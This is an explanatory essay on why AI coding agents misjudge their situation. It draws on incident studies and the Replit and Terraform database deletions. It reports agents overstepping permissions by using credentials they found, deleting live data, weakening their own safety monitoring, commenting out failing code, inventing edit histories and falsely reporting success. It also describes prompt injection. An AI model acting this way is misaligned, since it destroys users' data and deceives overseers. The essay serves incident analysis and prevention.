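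An agent can also misread its situation by assuming permission that nobody gave. One developer asked an agent to find out why a web service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, took secret keys from a file and sent them in a request, which exposed them in an outside company's logs. Being able to read the file did not give the agent permission to use the keys. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" for this.

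Users can unintentionally give an agent a false belief. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) presents a benchmark in which someone wrongly blames an agent's correct work for a later problem. The agent can then defend the work or damage it by trying to fix it. Such accusations are easy to make in long projects, where one agent often takes over from another and may have no record of why the earlier work was right.

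### How an early mistake persists

Each version of an agent's history includes the previous one, so a false entry remains until something corrects it. The entry can also lead the agent to create what looks like supporting evidence. If an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, it might write a script called "clean_test_data". When it reads the script an hour later, the name seems to confirm that the database is a test copy. Uber's software in Tempe had the opposite weakness of discarding an object's history too readily.

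A small error rate therefore matters more in a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of forming a false belief at each step and never corrects it, the chance that it has one after 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If the agent instead has a 20% chance of correcting a false belief at each later step, the chance that it holds one at any given moment settles at about 5%. The calculation is simplified, but it shows why regular checks help even when each one usually misses the error, as long as they come before any irreversible action.

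Agents differ in how readily they revise their understanding of a situation. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five language models on a puzzle with hidden rules. Some committed too strongly to an early guess and did not adjust when conditions changed. Others checked more, which made them more efficient but could reduce the number of puzzles they completed.

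### A study of 547 incidents

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects reports of harm from people's ordinary use of coding assistants. The researchers took 16,586 reports from the public GitHub issue trackers of 13 model projects. They used a vote among three language models to select 789 that described safety failures. Three people then read those and confirmed 547.

The same people coded each incident for what went wrong, what contributed to it, what task the user had set and how severe the result was. An incident could have several labels. In two trial rounds covering 69 reports, the two additional coders agreed almost perfectly with the first author (Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is complete agreement).

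The agents most often violated a user's instructions (221 incidents), carried out destructive operations (134) or bypassed access limits (100). Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 incidents, or 60%, as high or critical severity, and 170 involved data loss. Some damage built up gradually, as when one agent set up a $375-a-month database for 35 MB of data without checking how much data there was. The developer noticed only six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400.

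The contributing factors give a rough idea of how often misperception was involved. The last column is an interpretation, since the study does not use that category:

| Contributing factor | Incidents | Share | Misperception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a user's constraint too little priority | 244 | 44.6% | Usually not |
| Treats sensitive files like any others | 141 | 25.8% | Partly |
| Invents facts about the system or its state | 136 | 24.9% | Yes |
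| Sets up a tool without checking the environment | 134 | 24.5% | Often |
| Takes a shortcut that only appears to succeed | 122 | 22.3% | No |
| Fails to retrieve the current state | 105 | 19.2% | Yes |
| Mistakes a harmless task for a forbidden one | 15 | 2.7% | Yes |

Adding the three rows marked "yes" may count the same incident up to three times. Misperception contributed to between 136 incidents (25%), if the rows overlap as much as possible, and 256 (47%), if they do not overlap at all. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because Al Hasan and Biswas describe failures to retrieve the current state as the main precursor of invented facts. The outdated notes file, for example, counts as both.

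Including the tool problems could raise the upper limit to 71%. Many of these are arguably misperceptions too. In one case, an agent added a software library without checking whether it worked on the customer's hosting service, and the live system crashed.

It is also unclear whether the largest category involves misreading. An agent that overrides an instruction it has in view has not misread anything, but the study's explanation is that constraints drop out of the model's "active context", which is closer to forgetting them than overriding them.

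These percentages describe reported incidents, so they can't be converted into a risk per task. Nobody files a report when an agent works well, and developers are more likely to report a deleted database than a small mistake. Bug fixing and configuration account for over 65% of the incidents, but they may also be the tasks people most often give agents. Reports about a few popular tools, such as Claude Code, dominate the collection.

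The incidents also involve models that are no longer current. The number of labels for losing track of the session or workspace fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Longer model memories may explain the drop, but the study cannot confirm this because the reports do not always give the model version.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Al Hasan and Biswas add that the agent had run unauthorised commands. The agent may have misread the state of the database, lost track of the freeze or ignored it, and these facts alone don't establish which.

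A deletion in February 2026 is easier to reconstruct because Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, published a timeline under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks. Terraform records what it manages in a "state file", and its `destroy` command deletes everything listed there.

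Grigorev had put the new website in the same Terraform setup as his live course platform. The agent had advised him to keep them separate, but sharing saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The accident then developed as follows:

1. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev started work on a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create everything again.
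2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already made some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those. The agent reported that it was doing so.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
5. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
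6. The agent could not finish the deletion with the AWS tool. It announced that it would use `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources.
7. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the live database, its network and servers, and the automatic backups.

The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

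Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, which led the automation to misidentify what was "real" and what was safe to delete. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the later change of state file. The command `terraform destroy`, which would have removed roughly what Grigorev wanted to remove before that change, instead removed his business's main system. The agent's stated reason for using the command did not account for the change.

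Terraform worked as designed. In ISO's terms, the replaced state file was the triggering condition, and the agent's failure to update its understanding of the situation was a performance insufficiency. The lack of a rule requiring anyone to list the resources before deleting them was an insufficiency of specification. Grigorev's trust in the agent resembles that of an inattentive driver, and he blames himself for removing "the last safety layer".

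### False belief, wrong goal or attack

An agent can also delete a live database without misreading anything. Three invented cases have the same result but need different remedies:

| | What happens | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The agent takes the database for a test copy and clears it | Better information about the state |
| Wrong goal | The agent has correctly identified the database as live, but deletes it because that makes an error message disappear | Different training or incentives |
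| Attack | The agent reads a web page in which someone has hidden an instruction to delete the database | Security measures |

Some of the 547 incidents fit the second case. In one, a developer asked an agent to resolve errors caused by mismatched data types. The agent commented out the code that raised the errors so that it no longer ran, and later described this as "taking shortcuts". It had located the problem accurately, so better perception would not have helped.

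Prompt injection, an attack through hidden instructions, works because language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. Syed and colleagues cite a test of 30 agents in which attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent based on GPT-4. GPT-4 is an old model, but agents still have to read web pages and emails that strangers wrote.

An attacked agent may also falsely believe that the instruction came from its user. As with the stickers on a stop sign, the weakness can be the same with or without an attacker. Dividing the work between safety and security teams makes sense for agents too.

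Ezell and colleagues propose looking for several causes of each incident: system factors, such as training and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as a missing file or a hidden instruction; and errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. This makes remedies easier to find, because an operator who cannot retrain the model may still be able to change its tools. But the model's developer still needs to know whether the agent had a false belief or a wrong goal, because the two require different changes to the model.

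### Why logs are often not enough

A log usually records the agent's commands and their results. The command to delete a live database looks the same in the log whether the agent mistook the database for a test copy or identified it correctly. An attack that uses a hidden instruction can be easier to see, because the instruction should appear in the text the agent read.

In the building permit case, even a complete log may not be enough to determine why the agent made a false statement. The log contains the inspection result and the agent's claim that nothing was wrong. The agent may have misread the result, or it may have "understood" it and gone along with the simulated user, who kept pressing for a quick approval.

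Asking the agent afterwards why it acted does not settle the question either, because its answer is newly written text that may have little to do with what produced the action. In one of the 547 incidents, an agent whose changes had crashed a program made up a history of edits to explain the crash.

Reasoning that the agent writes down before it acts is better evidence. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a test. But they also cite evidence that penalising such reasoning in training can teach models to hide the behaviour. Syed and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect the model's actual computation.

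The most useful evidence would come from restoring the agent to the moment before the deletion, changing one fact and running it again many times. If the agent deletes the database in 60 of 100 runs with the original information, but in only 3 of 100 when the text clearly identifies the database as live, a false belief explains most of the deletions. If it still deletes the database in 58 runs with the changed text, a wrong goal is more likely.

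The word "live" might also act as a general warning, so the experiment needs a third set of runs in which the agent receives only a reminder to be careful. If deletions fall just as much in those runs, the experiment provides little evidence about what kind of database the agent had thought it was using.

Investigators can do this only if someone has kept the exact model version, its instructions, the full history and a copy of the environment. Public reports rarely include even the full commands. Al Hasan and Biswas attributed 9 of 15 incidents to the model and the other 6 to the scaffolding, a result they call preliminary. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools for investigators.

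Developers can also make an agent's beliefs easier to inspect in advance. *EvoBelief* keeps beliefs in a separate record, linked to evidence, and tests them when a prediction fails. An investigator can then trace which rule guided a plan. Such a record would have helped in Grigorev's case if it had included a prediction such as "this command will delete only the duplicates", which the agent could have tested before running the command.

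### Countermeasures

The most direct measure is to check the state before any irreversible action. Al Hasan and Biswas propose requiring an agent to read the current state before it changes anything important, and having people confirm the differences in critical files. For a deletion, the check should cover the exact items the command will remove, immediately before it runs. A check made before Grigorev's agent replaced the state file would have given the wrong result.

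Software that does not rely on an agent's own account should check whether the agent has completed its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but the state of the system contradicts it. In one benchmark, the rate was 44 to 52% in settings where only the agent had control, and 3% where an independent process could verify its actions. The settings differed in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole gap, and the rate measures false reports, not destructive actions. Confident wording or a long series of actions often misled language models that judged the agents' work, so having a second model read an agent's report is a poor substitute for querying the system's database.

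Separating test systems from live ones reduces the harm when a check fails. If the agent's password works only on the test copy, a mistaken deletion cannot reach the live data. Like keeping a driverless taxi off freeways, this restricts what the system can do, and it protects against wrong goals and many attacks as well as false beliefs. None of these studies measures how much separation reduces accidents, but the mechanism is simple. An agent whose job is to repair the live system needs access to it, so the operator has to rely instead on narrow permissions and backups that the agent cannot delete.

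Grigorev made several changes of this kind. He moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and created backups outside Terraform's control. Software now restores a backup to a new database every night and checks that it works. His agent no longer runs Terraform commands; he reviews each plan and runs it himself.

Agents can also ask when their authority is unclear. Jia and colleagues tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios, once telling them that they were "trusted to operate independently" and once reminding them of the limits of their permission and the risks of their actions. A language model classified 47.1% of the 25,728 runs as unsafe on average, and more than 60% in scenarios with misleading context. The reminders lowered the rate in most categories of risk.

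Those rates do not describe ordinary use, because another model played a user who pressed the agent to break its limits, and several of the 12 models were already old. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more informative. It suggests that some unsafe actions happen because the agent has not been told clearly what it may do, which an operator can correct in a sentence or two. But a reminder cannot replace a technical limit, because the agent still has to recognise when the reminder applies.

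People who receive too many requests for confirmation may approve them without reading, a problem that Syed and colleagues list as "approval fatigue". The content of a request matters as much as its frequency. Grigorev's agent told him it was about to run `terraform destroy`, and he let it proceed because the message described the method but not the targets. He would probably have stopped it if the message had listed the course database by name.
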